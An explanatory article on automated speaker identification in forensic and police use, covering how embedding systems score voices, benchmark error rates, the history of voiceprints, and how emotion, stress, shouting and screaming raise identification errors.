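# Automated speaker identification in law enforcement: emotional speech, error rates and forensic use

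## How automated speaker identification works

Automated speaker identification uses software to compare recordings of speech and judge whether the same person is talking in them. It differs from speech recognition, which turns speech into text. Police use it on threatening calls and intercepted conversations, prisons and immigration authorities use it on calls they monitor, and some banks use it to check who is on the line. In criminal cases, the questioned recording, whose speaker is in dispute, is often a threat or a call for help, and the speaker may be shouting or frightened. The known recording, which police hold of an identified person for comparison, is usually something much calmer, such as an interview. A system that works well on two calm recordings can do much worse when only one of them is calm.

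The term "automated speaker identification" covers three tasks that people easily confuse. In verification, the system answers yes or no to whether a voice belongs to one claimed or suspected person. In identification, it picks the best match from a list of candidates. The right speaker is always on that list in a closed-set test, but may well be missing from it in a real search. In forensic voice comparison, the examiner assesses how much more probable the findings are if one speaker made both recordings than if two speakers did, and reports this as a likelihood ratio. *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, a review of the field by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), makes much the same distinctions.

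### From a recording to a score

A modern system can begin all three tasks with the same computation. Suppose the questioned recording is a ten-second voicemail and the system is a neural network called ECAPA-TDNN. Desplanques, Thienpondt and Demuynck introduced the network in *ECAPA-TDNN* (2020), and researchers still compare other systems with it.

Many systems first run a detector that removes the parts of a recording without speech, such as pauses, line noise or a slammed door in a voicemail. Desplanques and colleagues trained their system without a detector. A later stage of the network can do much the same by giving very little weight to stretches without speech. If a second person talks on the recording, someone also has to separate the voices, because the network produces a single result for whatever audio it receives.

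Next the software turns the sound into numbers. For each 25-millisecond window, it computes 80 numbers that describe how the sound's energy is spread across low and high frequencies. Each window starts 10 milliseconds after the previous one, so ten seconds of speech gives about 1,000 overlapping windows and 80,000 numbers. These acoustic features still combine the effects of the words, the room, the telephone line, the mood and the speaker.

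The network reduces them to 192. Its early layers combine each window with its neighbours, and rescale the results using averages over the whole recording. A pooling stage then turns a sequence of any length into a list of fixed length, by means of weighted averages. Write h_t for the value of one channel of the network at window t, and α_t for the weight that the network gives to that window, with the weights adding up to 1. The pooling stage computes

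μ = Σ α_t h_t  and  σ = √(Σ α_t h_t² − μ²),

a weighted mean and a weighted standard deviation. Each channel has its own weights, since a speaker's habits in vowels and in consonants show up at different moments. A last layer compresses all these means and deviations into 192 numbers, and that list is the speaker embedding.

The network gets its internal settings from training. Desplanques and colleagues trained it to identify which of 5,994 speakers was talking, using VoxCeleb2, a collection of celebrity speech from YouTube. They also made six altered copies of every utterance, with added noise, background chatter, echo, a changed tempo or audio compression, so that the network would learn to rely on features that survive such changes. After training, the part that picks out speakers is no longer needed, and the network is used to produce embeddings. An embedding contains whatever helped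 the network tell those 5,994 people apart in those clips. None of its 192 numbers was designed to represent pitch or accent, and an examiner cannot read such traits from them.

The known recording goes through the same steps, which leaves two lists of 192 numbers, a and b. The usual way to compare them is the cosine of the angle between them:

score = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The score is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. Many systems then adjust this score. Desplanques and colleagues also compared each recording with up to 1,000 other speakers, and rescaled the score according to how high the recording tends to score against strangers. Without this step, a recording that resembles everybody a little would produce too many high scores.

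### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

To get a yes or a no out of a score, someone has to choose a threshold. The system reports a match for any score above it. A false match occurs when two different speakers score above the threshold, and a miss occurs when one speaker's two recordings score below it. Here are invented scores for twenty pairs of recordings:

| Who is speaking | Scores |
|---|---|
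| The same person in both recordings | 0.82, 0.77, 0.74, 0.69, 0.66, 0.61, 0.58, 0.52, 0.44, 0.31 |
| Two different people | 0.55, 0.47, 0.39, 0.33, 0.28, 0.22, 0.17, 0.11, 0.06, −0.02 |

The rows overlap. One pair of strangers scores 0.55, and one person's two recordings score only 0.31. No threshold separates the rows cleanly, so moving it mostly trades one error for the other:

| Threshold | Misses | False matches |
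|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 0.40 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.45 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.50 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.60 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

At 0.45 both error rates are 20%, and that is the equal error rate (EER) of this imaginary system. The EER is handy for ranking systems because it is a single number, but it is a poor guide to where the threshold should go. That depends on how bad each error is and on how often the two recordings really do come from one person. Shangguan, Xu and Wang (2026), in *OpenSVBench*, a large comparison of public systems, therefore also report a detection cost:

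cost = C_miss × P × (miss rate) + C_false × (1 − P) × (false-match rate).

P is the expected share of same-speaker pairs, and the two C's are the weights given to each type of error. They set P to 0.05 and both C's to 1, which gives the invented system a weighted error of 0.38 at a threshold of 0.30, 0.20 at 0.45 and 0.02 at 0.60. When same-speaker pairs are this rare, the strictest threshold has by far the lowest weighted error, even though it misses four in ten of those pairs. An investigator who is more worried about missing a suspect would set C_miss higher and might well choose a lower threshold.

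Researchers find the EER threshold after the test, using the correct answers, whereas a police unit has to fix its threshold in advance. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that acoustic differences between two recordings lower the scores of same-speaker pairs. If every score in the upper row drops by 0.20, as a crude imitation of that effect, and the threshold stays at 0.45, the misses rise from two in ten to five in ten, and the operator sees no warning of the change.

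### Benchmark results

Most published error rates come from tests on VoxCeleb1. This dataset contains over 100,000 utterances from YouTube videos of 1,251 celebrities, according to *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026). The most popular test uses its original list of pairs, VoxCeleb1-O. On this test, i-vectors, a statistical method that came before neural embeddings, had an EER of 8.8%. ECAPA-TDNN reduced that to 0.87% in 2020. *ESPnet-SPK* (Jung, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported 0.39% for ECAPA-TDNN when its input came from WavLM, a large network that had already learned general patterns of speech from unlabelled recordings. *Enhancing Speaker Verification with w2v-BERT 2.0 and Knowledge Distillation guided Structured Pruning* (Li, Cheng and Li, 2025) reported 0.12% using an even larger network of the same general kind, trained on 4.5 million hours of audio in 143 languages.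 VoxCeleb1-O has about 37,000 pairs, so 0.12% is about 44 wrong decisions.

None of these figures is an error rate for a criminal case. The 37,000 pairs come from only 40 speakers and are not limited to people who might be hard to tell apart. *Sparsity-Inducing Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification* (2026) describes the hard list, VoxCeleb1-H, as 550,894 pairs from 1,190 speakers, with both recordings in a pair from speakers of the same gender and nationality. That is closer to a case in which the police have a male suspect with a local accent and the defence says the speaker was another local man. ECAPA-TDNN's EER on the hard list is 2.12%, more than double its figure on the original list, and the EER of Li and colleagues' system rises from 0.12% to 0.55%.

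Those test recordings are still of celebrities on YouTube, as is the systems' training data. Error rates rise much more on other material. *Revisiting Label-Free Speaker Embedding Enhancement with vMF Profile Likelihood* (2026) reports that the same ECAPA-TDNN model has an EER of 0.91% on VoxCeleb1-O and 18.28% on CN-Celeb, a collection of Chinese speech. Training on suitable material closes part of the gap. Li and colleagues got 4.67% when they trained their system on CN-Celeb's own training recordings, which is still nearly forty times their best VoxCeleb figure.

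In the broadest check, Shangguan and colleagues ran 18 public systems on 9.15 million pairs of recordings in 11 kinds of situation, including distant microphones, overlapping talkers, changes of device and gaps of years. The best system, which also builds on w2v-BERT 2.0, had an average EER of 9.96%. The strongest systems had EERs of around 20–22% on the tests of accent and dialect, and around 26–27% when the two recordings came from different genres of speech. The test sets mix several differences at once, so genre alone may not explain the 26%, and the researchers left out the score adjustments that a careful user would add. Even so, the gap between 0.12% and 10% is too large to be explained by these details.

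The length of the recording also affects accuracy, which matters in police work because a threat can be just two words long. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FineSpeaker*, trained ECAPA-TDNN from scratch and tested it on full VoxCeleb1-O recordings and on shorter pieces of them. The EER was 0.98% on full recordings, 2.9% on two seconds, 7.4% on one second and 18.6% on half a second. Their own system, designed for short speech, still had an EER of 9.1% on half a second.

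The manner of speaking also affects accuracy. *Enhancing Speaker Verification with Whispered Speech via Post-Processing* (2026) reports that one recent system had an EER of 0.12% when both recordings were in a normal voice, 2.30% when both were whispered, and 6.77% when one was normal and the other whispered. Whispering itself therefore raises the error rate, but comparing a whisper with a normal voice raises it more. Comparing a shouted threat with a calm interview involves a similar mismatch.

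An average error rate is also a poor guide to how reliably a system will recognise a particular defendant. Yang and colleagues describe a 2025 comparison of four generations of systems in which the average improved with each generation, but some speakers remained hard to recognise. They warn against treating 0.87% or 0.39% as the error rate in an individual case. An examiner has to test the system on recordings that resemble the ones in dispute.

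### The rise and fall of voiceprints

Very low error rates from controlled experiments have misled this field before. Language Log's *"Voiceprint" springs eternal* traces the word "voiceprint" to a 1918 newspaper joke, written before any technology existed for making one, about sleuths who would catch telephone users by the voice prints they left on the transmitter. Serious work began at Bell Telephone Laboratories, where engineers built the sound spectrograph, which draws speech on paper as a pattern of energy over time and frequency. During the Second World War, two Bell researchers, C.H.G. Gray and G.A. Kopp, investigated whether these drawings, called spectrograms, could identify speakers in intercepted enemy radio traffic.

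Gray and Kopp's 1944 report stayed classified until 1960. In Yang and colleagues' account, the report was cautious. Gray and Kopp knew that a speaker's patterns change with the microphone, the transmission, the situation, emotional state and deliberate disguise. They wanted examiners to listen to the voices as well as look at the patterns. They also wanted figures on how common each vocal feature was, because sharing a common feature is weaker evidence than sharing a rare one. The report contained no error rates, and there is no surviving record that anyone used the method successfully in the war.

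Lawrence Kersta, also of Bell Laboratories, revived the idea in 1962 with much less caution. His examiners compared spectrograms of the same ten common words, mainly by eye, and he reported 99.65% correct identifications. The test was a closed set, meaning every speaker was on the examiners' list. It also used isolated words recorded around the same time, so the examiners never had to identify a voice that had changed over months. Kersta founded a company called Voiceprint Laboratories, and by 1974, according to Language Log, he claimed more than 600 cases for over 75 law enforcement agencies.

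Other researchers could not reproduce Kersta's results. Michigan State Police's *Voice Identification Research*, the report of a project that the US Department of Justice funded partly to check his method, cites two groups that found much higher error rates. It adds that no published experiment had dealt directly with the kind of comparison made in criminal investigations.

In the large test that had been missing, Michigan State University trained 29 examiners and had them make 34,996 visual comparisons. In the conditions closest to forensic work, when the examiners had to decide every time, they made about 6% false identifications and 13% false eliminations (false matches and misses in the previous tables). The researchers estimated that if the examiners had been allowed to give no opinion when unsure, these rates would have fallen to about 2% and 5%, but they would have decided only 74%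 of the comparisons. A later survey of 2,000 comparisons by FBI examiners found rates of 0.31% and 0.53%, with a decision in only 34.8% of them. Declining hard cases makes an examiner look more accurate, so a low error rate is hard to interpret without knowing the share of cases decided.

Courts disagreed about the method, and the FBI asked for an outside review. In a 1979 report, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, found that neither theory nor representative data adequately supported the method's assumptions about how much one speaker's voice varies and how much different speakers' voices overlap. It urged great caution in forensic use. The FBI kept using the method for some years, but by the early 1990s the practice was in decline. Specialists now mostly avoid the word "voiceprint", though it survives in US federal law, technical papers and some police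 laboratories.

### Why a voice is not a fixed mark

The comparison with fingerprints fails because a voice is something a person does. The ridges on a finger stay much the same whatever the person feels or intends. Michigan State Police noted half a century ago that a speaker rarely says a word exactly the same way twice, even in immediate succession, and listed mood, speaking rate and emphasis among the reasons. Yang and colleagues add stress, tiredness, illness, background noise and the other person in the conversation. The whole voice also shifts over longer periods. Queen Elizabeth II's vowels, for example, changed substantially between her Christmas broadcasts of the 1950s and those around 1970. People can also change their voices on purpose by whispering, speaking in falsetto or putting on an accent.

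Another difficulty is that software can now produce new sentences in a particular person's voice from a short sample. In a 2025 experiment by Barrington and colleagues, which used clones of more than 200 speakers, listeners judged the clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. A recording may therefore closely match a known speaker even if that person never spoke on it.

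Voices can still be useful as evidence. The variation within one speaker's voice is often small compared with the differences between speakers, or the benchmark results would be impossible. But the two can overlap, as in the table of invented scores, and this can cause errors. The amount of overlap depends on the recordings.

Experiments with x-vectors, the type of speaker embedding that ECAPA-TDNN improved on, showed that they retain information about the words spoken, the recording channel and the length of the utterance, as well as information that distinguishes speakers. One person's recordings therefore produce a spread of embeddings, which can overlap with those of other people. Where a recording falls within that spread depends partly on how the person was speaking.

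## How emotion and stress change a voice

Strong emotion changes a person's breathing and tightens muscles, including the ones that produce speech. This changes the sound of the voice and the numbers that software computes from it. The size and even the direction of the change vary a good deal from person to person.

### How the body produces speech

Speech begins when air from the lungs pushes apart the vocal folds, two bands of tissue in the larynx, which then close and open again many times a second. Listeners hear the rate of this vibration as pitch, and it is measured in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. The buzzing sound then passes through the throat, mouth and nose, known together as the vocal tract, which strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. The strengthened frequencies, called formants, depend on the size of the speaker's vocal tract and on the position of the tongue,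 jaw and lips, which is why each vowel has its own pattern of formants.

*Voice Stress Analysis* (Van Puyvelde, Neyt and colleagues, 2018) reviews how stress changes the voice. Stress tightens a muscle that stretches the vocal folds, so they vibrate faster and the pitch rises. It also increases the air pressure below the folds, which makes the voice louder. Rapid or irregular breathing leaves time for fewer syllables per breath and causes pauses in odd places. Tension in the throat and mouth can move the formants.

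Two other changes are harder to hear but still matter to software. One is in spectral balance, or how the energy divides between low and high frequencies. When 82 students did difficult speaking tasks, the energy between 1,600 and 4,500 Hz increased. The other is in voice quality, such as roughness or breathiness. Researchers measure it partly through jitter and shimmer, the small irregularities in the timing and strength of successive vibrations.

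### Anger

Much research on emotional speech uses actors, who may exaggerate. *Measuring negative emotions and stress through acoustic correlates in speech* (Schewski, Magimai Doss and colleagues, 2025) excludes such work and reviews 39 studies of healthy adults in real or induced states. Only three covered anger. The review links anger to higher pitch, louder speech and a faster rate, but the three studies don't fully agree. Average pitch rose in one and fell in another, where it also varied more. In the third, a driving simulation designed to provoke both "hot" and "cold" anger, the lowest pitch and the peak energy rose but the timing stayed the same. The distinction between hot and cold anger is useful because some people shout when angry, while others grow quiet and precise.

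Recordings of real anger mostly fit the louder, higher pattern. Van Puyvelde and colleagues describe angry calls to the police in which pitch was higher and covered a wider range. In another collection of angry speech, the first two formants also rose, the words were louder and the vowels were longer.

*The effects of anger on automated long-term-spectra based speaker-identification* (Ortega-Rodríguez, Solís-Sánchez and colleagues, 2022) measured how anger affects automatic voice comparison. Thirty-two young Costa Rican men were each recorded talking twice about daily life and once about something that had made them angry. For the angry recording, the men were alone and had been told not to fake anger by raising their voices. A program then compared 30-second stretches of speech by their average energy at each frequency (the average spectrum), using a correlation that ignores overall loudness.

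Two calm recordings of the same man had an average correlation of 0.950, compared with 0.934 for a calm and an angry recording. In an earlier experiment, calm recordings of two different speakers had an average correlation of 0.890. The researchers describe the effect of anger as a shift of 33% towards another speaker, although these three averages give about 27%. For the five angriest men, the shift was close to 50%. None of the men reported being furious, and the average anger rating was only 2.9 on a five-point scale, so a real threat might well produce a larger shift.

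An average spectrum is a much cruder tool than a speaker embedding, and the percentages don't carry over to modern systems. They don't carry over to every strong emotion either. In an older experiment that used the same kind of comparison, researchers stressed speakers with electric shocks and found no significant effect.

### Fear and sadness

Fear is probably the emotion that matters most in emergency calls, but there is little evidence on it. Schewski and colleagues found only two studies, which showed no consistent pattern. People who had read frightening stories spoke louder, faster and at a higher pitch, with fewer and shorter pauses. People who were nervous about giving a talk also spoke at a higher pitch, but with longer pauses. Anxiety can also make a voice quieter, as it did for volunteers who spent 14 days in a crowded space simulation.

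Real calls give a somewhat clearer picture. In several hundred police emergency calls that Van Puyvelde and colleagues describe, frightened callers had higher pitch, a wider pitch range and faster speech. A separate study of a single vowel in emergency calls, which Schewski and colleagues include under stress, found higher pitch, a higher first formant, lower second and third formants, and a noisier voice. The angry speech described above had a higher second formant, so fear and anger may not change a voice in the same direction.

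*Effects of mild-to-moderate sensorineural hearing loss and signal amplification* compares emotional sentences with each speaker's own neutral sentences, in units of that speaker's normal variation (standard deviations). On average, pitch was 4.0 units higher in sad sentences, 5.0 in angry ones and 5.8 in fearful ones, even though sadness is often thought to make speech low and slow. The first three formants hardly changed in sad sentences. The spread around the sad average was 5.4 units, so some sad sentences were probably no higher than the neutral ones. The label "sad" covers both sobbing and mere dejection, which may sound very different.

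### Stress and mental effort

Psychological stress is the response to a threat or demand that seems too much to cope with, and researchers have studied it far more than fear. Schewski and colleagues could check average pitch in 19 stress studies, and it rose in 15 of them. Results for jitter, shimmer and speaking rate were inconsistent.

That count may make the effect look more dependable than it is. de Lacerda Veiga, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *The Fundamental Frequency of Voice as a Potential Stress Biomarker*, pooled ten studies and found an average rise in pitch of 0.55 standard deviations. Studies that find nothing are less likely to be published, and a statistical correction for this reduced the rise to 0.17, with a margin of error that included zero. The uncorrected rise was 0.79 in spontaneous speech but only 0.14 when people read a set text. Threats and police interviews are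 mostly spontaneous, so the larger figure is more relevant, though it doesn't include the correction. In the experiment reported in *Voice as objective biomarker of stress*, average pitch did not follow the stress hormone cortisol.

Cognitive load, the mental effort that a task demands, usually has smaller effects. Thirteen military pilots in a flight simulator raised their pitch by an average of 7 Hz and their loudness by 1 decibel (dB) as the load increased. Van Puyvelde and colleagues report these figures and the ones below, which give average pitch in calmer and more demanding conditions:

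| Speaker and situation | Calmer | More demanding | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot before a helicopter crash | 124 Hz | 200 Hz | +62% |
| Another pilot before a crash | 115 Hz | 163 Hz | +42% |
| Electricity system operator, New York blackout of 1977 | 138 Hz | 136 Hz | −1% |
| His superior, same blackout | 147 Hz | 155 Hz | +5% |
| 20 volunteers doing two difficult tasks at once | 107 Hz | 119 Hz | +11% |
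| 108 volunteers doing a colour-naming task under time pressure | 114 Hz | 122 Hz | +7% |

The 20 volunteers also spoke nearly 8 dB louder and shortened their words by 12%. The dramatic figures all come from life-threatening emergencies, which no laboratory can reproduce. Each comes from a single speaker, in a recording that attracted attention because something terrible happened, so a 62% rise can't be assumed to be typical of frightened people.

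### Shouting and speech over noise

Vocal effort is how forcefully a person speaks, from whispering to shouting. It often increases with anger or fear, but it is separate from emotion. People shout calmly to someone across a field, and a terrified person may whisper so that an intruder won't hear. People also raise their voices involuntarily in noisy places, which is called the Lombard effect. A prisoner who sounds agitated on the phone may just be talking over noise in the corridor. *Analysis of Human Scream and Its Impact on Text-Independent Speaker Verification* (2017) treats both vocal effort and the Lombard effect as well-established causes of poor performance in automatic speech systems.

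Shouting changes many of the same features of a voice as emotion does, so their effects are hard to separate. Higher air pressure makes the voice louder, moves energy towards the high frequencies and tends to raise the pitch. Shouting also opens the jaw wider, which raises the first formant. Loudness is a poor clue in a recording because it depends on the distance to the microphone and many devices adjust the volume automatically. Turning down the volume does not remove the other changes.

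Some researchers have tried to separate the causes. Those in the flight-simulator study checked that the small rises in pitch and loudness were not a response to noise. Ortega-Rodríguez and colleagues discouraged their speakers from raising their voices and used a measure that ignores loudness, but still found an effect of anger. The men may have spoken more forcefully despite the instructions.

An examiner could also mistake the effects of physical exertion for emotion. Twelve men talking on exercise bikes produced fewer syllables per breath and paused more often in the wrong places, although they articulated just as fast. Somebody who phones after a chase or a fight may have the same broken phrasing. Examiners can usually hear that a speaker is shouting, out of breath or next to a busy road, but they have much more difficulty establishing from the sound alone that the speaker is angry.

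### How far speakers differ

The two men in the New York blackout were on the same calls, but their highest pitch moved in opposite directions. The superior's rose from 193 to 218 Hz, and he became louder. The operator's fell slightly, from 202 to 197 Hz, and his loudness stayed the same. In another case, a pilot's average pitch rose from 117 to 150 Hz at the first sign of trouble, while his co-pilot's voice did not change dramatically until just before the crash, when its pitch averaged 204 Hz. Van Puyvelde and colleagues suggest that professional role and habits of coping explain some of these differences.

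Larger groups also show that pitch changes differ from person to person. When 51 people exercised on a stair machine, pitch rose in 61% of them, fell in 14% and stayed the same in the rest. In an experiment with upsetting pictures, the lowest part of the pitch range rose in anxious people and fell in people with low anxiety.

Culture also affects how emotion changes a voice. van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri (2023), in *Modelling individual and cross-cultural variation in the mapping of emotions*, fitted statistical models to more than 3,000 minutes of speech in which people meant to convey particular emotions. Differences between individuals, cultures and the sexes contributed more to the models' predictions than any pattern common to everyone. Emotion that people mean to convey may follow convention more closely than real emotion does, so the relative contributions could differ in actual calls.

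To correct an angry recording, an examiner would therefore need to know how that particular speaker sounds when angry, because there is no standard "anger effect" to subtract. However, the known recording is usually a calm interview.

### Why speaker embeddings change with emotion

The software described earlier begins with the energy in 80 frequency bands, so changes in pitch, formants and spectral balance affect its input. Training should remove some of their influence, because it adjusts the network to place all of one speaker's clips close together. But a network can only learn to ignore kinds of variation found in its training clips. VoxCeleb2 includes a range of emotions, but presumably few clips of people who fear for their lives. The network is also likely to retain information about a speaker's usual pitch and formants, because it helps tell people apart.

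Ulgen, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing Emotional Clusters in Speaker Embeddings*, tested how much emotional information remains in the embeddings. For each speaker, they took up to 320 recordings and had an algorithm sort the embeddings into four groups without emotion labels. They measured how well the groups matched the neutral, happy, sad and angry recordings using the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for random sorting and 1 for a perfect match, and averaged the result over speakers.

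For ECAPA-TDNN the index was 0.91 on ESD, a collection of very clean recordings with strong emotions and the same sentences in each emotion. Although the network was trained only to separate speakers, one person's embeddings fell almost perfectly into groups by emotion. The index was only 0.25 to 0.28 on three other collections, and lowest on IEMOCAP, which has echo and overlapping speech. Words, noise and echo also move the embeddings, which blurs the groups. Police recordings are more like IEMOCAP than ESD in these respects, so an examiner should expect embeddings to group only loosely by emotion.

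A spread within one speaker's embeddings does harm only if it makes speakers harder to separate. Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Styles Hide in Deep Speaker Embeddings*, looked at exactly this. They used ten speakers from ESD and ten from IEMOCAP, and put the neutral recordings in one set and the angry, happy, sad and surprised ones in another. Three networks pretrained on VoxCeleb produced the embeddings: ECAPA-TDNN and two others called the d-vector and the r-vector. Three standard algorithms then tried to group the recordings by speaker. These are the adjusted Rand indices, this time measuring how well the groups matched the speakers, with the neutral result first and the emotional result second:

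| Collection and algorithm | d-vector | r-vector | ECAPA-TDNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, k-means | 0.84 / 0.73 | 0.87 / 0.87 | 1.00 / 0.87 |
| ESD, spectral | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.99 / 0.82 |
| ESD, agglomerative | 0.96 / 0.85 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| IEMOCAP, k-means | 0.34 / 0.16 | 0.79 / 0.70 | 0.74 / 0.67 |
| IEMOCAP, spectral | 0.43 / 0.24 | 0.88 / 0.85 | 0.84 / 0.78 |
| IEMOCAP, agglomerative | 0.32 / 0.18 | 0.75 / 0.74 | 0.69 / 0.62 |

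Emotional speech gave a lower index in 14 of the 18 comparisons, including all nine on IEMOCAP. The index fell most for the d-vector, the weakest of the three networks. It fell only slightly for the r-vector, and hardly at all on ESD. A second measure, of how compact and well separated the speakers' groups are, fell in all 18 comparisons, for example from 0.28 to 0.16 for ECAPA-TDNN on ESD with k-means. So the embeddings changed even when the algorithm still sorted nearly everyone correctly.

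With only ten speakers, an embedding can shift a long way without reaching the nearest of the nine other people, whereas a large database would contain many more voices it could be confused with. The emotional set also mixed four emotions, so the figures can't show which one caused the errors. Most importantly for casework, the researchers never grouped neutral and emotional recordings together, so they didn't test emotion mismatch, where the speaker is in different emotional states in the two recordings, such as a calm interview and an angry threat. Tests that included it found much higher error rates. In one, *InterBias-SV* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), the average EER was 8.3% when both recordings were neutral and 25.6% when one was neutral and the other fearful.

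Conversely, a network trained to recognise emotion can also capture information about who is speaking. *Privacy versus Emotion Preservation Trade-offs in Emotion-Preserving Speaker Anonymization* (2024) describes networks trained only to recognise four emotions. Their embeddings still grouped by speaker, and one simple extra layer was enough to tell speakers apart. It would therefore be hard to remove every trace of emotion from an embedding without losing some of what identifies the speaker.

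### Screams, laughter and crying

Unlike a yell, which still contains words, a scream is a sustained, powerful sound with no vowels or consonants to reveal the speaker's habits. It is also very high in pitch, so the frequencies it contains are far apart. The vocal tract can only shape frequencies that are present in the sound, so a scream reveals less of the tract's individual shape.

Nandwana and Hansen (2014), in *Analysis and identification of human scream*, found that speaker recognition systems were unreliable on screams and that listeners could tell little about who was screaming. The 2017 scream study also found an older, statistical type of system unreliable on screams. Neither result is much evidence of how current neural networks perform, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to do well on sounds so unlike their training data.

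People can tell, to some extent, whether two screams came from the same person. Engelberg, Schwartz and Gouzoules (2019), in *Do human screams permit individual recognition?*, played pairs of screams to 104 listeners and asked whether one person or two had produced them. The listeners were right 73% of the time, excluding some easy pairs made from a single altered recording. In an earlier test by other researchers, ten listeners did no better than chance.

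The 73% is probably an overestimate. Most of the screams came from actors, who may scream more uniformly than people in real danger. Some same-person pairs also came from a single bout of screaming, and those presumably shared a microphone and a room. Even so, listeners do far better with ordinary speech. Their sensitivity score, where 0 is guessing, was 1.4 for screams, against 3.5 in an earlier study of a single spoken vowel. *The emotional canvas of human screams* (Engelberg, Schwartz and Gouzoules, 2021) later found that differences in duration and roughness were associated with the emotion listeners heard, so two screams by one person may not sound much alike if they have different causes.

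Laughter and crying can make it hard to recognize even a speaker's sex. Lavan, Domone and colleagues (2018), in *Speaker Sex Perception from Spontaneous and Volitional Nonverbal Vocalizations*, asked 44 listeners whether a man or a woman was laughing, crying or producing a series of short vowels. The men's vowels had an average pitch of about 140 Hz, but their laughter and crying could go above 350 Hz. As the pitch rose, listeners mistook men for women more often and took longer to decide. In a second experiment, listeners made more mistakes about men when the laughter was real than when it was produced on request, which suggests that losing control of the voice matters as well as the type of sound.

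Most answers were still correct, with accuracy above 70% for most types of sound. The experiment also had only five speakers, three of them men. But its results are a reason not to rule out a male suspect just because a sobbing caller sounded female.

Most of these listeners heard one short sound at a time or compared two of the same type, but an investigator with a recorded scream usually has only ordinary speech from the suspect to compare it with. Lavan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who didn't know the speakers could not match them across different types of sound, such as laughter and vowels.

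## How much emotional speech raises error rates

Speaker recognition systems make more errors when one recording is neutral and the other is emotional, but the size of the increase depends heavily on the test. Comparing neutral voices with frightened ones has tripled the equal error rate (EER) in acted speech, while comparing neutral voices with angry ones raised it by less than half in podcast conversations.

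### Acted emotion in twelve networks

The tripling comes from Kamel and colleagues, who tested twelve networks on RAVDESS, a collection in which 24 actors speak two short sentences in eight emotional states. Each network compared 10,000 pairs of neutral recordings and 1,250 pairs in every other condition. These are the average EERs:

| Emotion | Both recordings in this emotion | One neutral, one in this emotion |
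|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 8.3% | – |
| Calm | 10.6% | 13.6% |
| Surprised | 11.6% | 17.0% |
| Disgusted | 13.1% | 21.0% |
| Happy | 15.1% | 21.0% |
| Sad | 17.7% | 20.0% |
| Fearful | 19.1% | 25.6% |
| Angry | 19.9% | 23.8% |

In the last column, which is closest to most real cases, fear raised error rates the most, followed by anger. But error rates were also higher for emotional speech than for neutral speech when both recordings had the same emotion, so emotion mismatch can't be the whole explanation.

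Comparing fearful speech with neutral speech gave an EER of 25.6%, higher than when both recordings were neutral (8.3%) or both were fearful (19.1%). This suggests that the mismatch itself raises the error rate, because if fearful speech were only harder to recognise, the mixed figure should fall between the other two. The mixed figure was higher than both matched figures for all seven emotions, but the relative effects of emotion and mismatch varied. With sadness, most of the rise was already there when both recordings were sad, while with disgust, the mismatch added more than the emotion did.

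These averages are a poor guide to how a police system would perform, because they combine two different kinds of network. Seven of the twelve, including ECAPA-TDNN, were trained to tell speakers apart. The other five, such as WavLM, were trained only on general patterns of speech, with no further training to recognise speakers. Across the study's 17 experiments, average EERs ranged from 9.8% to 18.1% for the speaker-trained networks and from 33.1% to 41.5% for the general speech models.

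Kamel and colleagues don't give separate emotion results for the general models and the speaker-trained networks, but their figures can be used to calculate a lower limit on the second group's error rate with fearful speech. The twelve EERs for neutral against fearful speech had a standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points. If all of that spread came from the difference between the two groups, the general models would average about 44% and the speaker-trained networks about 12.5%. Any smaller difference would put the speaker-trained networks higher. On neutral pairs they presumably did no worse than the overall 8.3%, since they were the better group. So even the speaker-trained networks went from at most 8.3% to at least 12%, and the real rise may well be larger.

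A second run on RAVDESS produced much lower error rates for matched speech than the main run, and the study doesn't explain why. The average EER was 5.4% for neutral pairs, 7.3% for fearful pairs and 7.8% for angry pairs. Disgust had the highest, at 9.4%. The second run had only 288 pairs per network in each condition, and the study reports none that mix neutral and emotional speech. In both runs, the EER was higher for matched fear than for neutral speech, by 11 percentage points in the main run and 2 in the second.

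Kamel and colleagues disclose other weaknesses. They could not confirm which version of a network had produced some of their results, and an older version of their software could replace one network with another without recording the change. They also lack the scores of individual pairs, so their averages have no margins of error. The 25.6% figure is good evidence that fear raises error rates, but much weaker evidence of the size of the increase.

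### Which emotions are worst together

*Employing Emotion Cues to Verify Speakers in Emotional Talking Environments* (2017) used a type of statistical model that predates neural embeddings and found the lowest equal error rate (EER) for neutral speech and the highest for angry speech.

Pappagari, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *X-Vectors Meet Emotions*, then tested an x-vector network that had learned from 12,872 speakers. They used three collections. In IEMOCAP, ten actors hold scripted and improvised conversations in pairs. In CREMA-D, 91 actors perform emotions using 12 fixed sentences. MSP-Podcast consists of natural speech from podcasts. The researchers only compared speakers of the same sex, because a man and a woman are relatively easy to tell apart. They got these EERs:

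| Emotions in the pair | IEMOCAP (acted) | CREMA-D (acted) | MSP-Podcast (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral and neutral | 39.4% | 26.9% | 9.0% |
| Angry and angry | 42.2% | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Happy and happy | 41.5% | 25.8% | 15.4% |
| Sad and sad | 40.5% | 20.3% | 13.3% |
| Neutral and angry | 44.4% | 32.4% | 13.0% |
| Neutral and happy | 43.2% | 31.1% | 11.6% |
| Neutral and sad | 43.3% | 28.4% | 11.9% |
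| Angry and happy | 44.1% | 30.3% | 18.2% |
| Angry and sad | 44.4% | 34.7% | 17.3% |
| Happy and sad | 42.5% | 34.1% | 14.0% |

In every collection, the pair of emotions with the highest error rate included anger. The other emotion in the pair was happiness in MSP-Podcast, sadness in CREMA-D, and either sadness or neutral speech in IEMOCAP. The researchers did not test fear.

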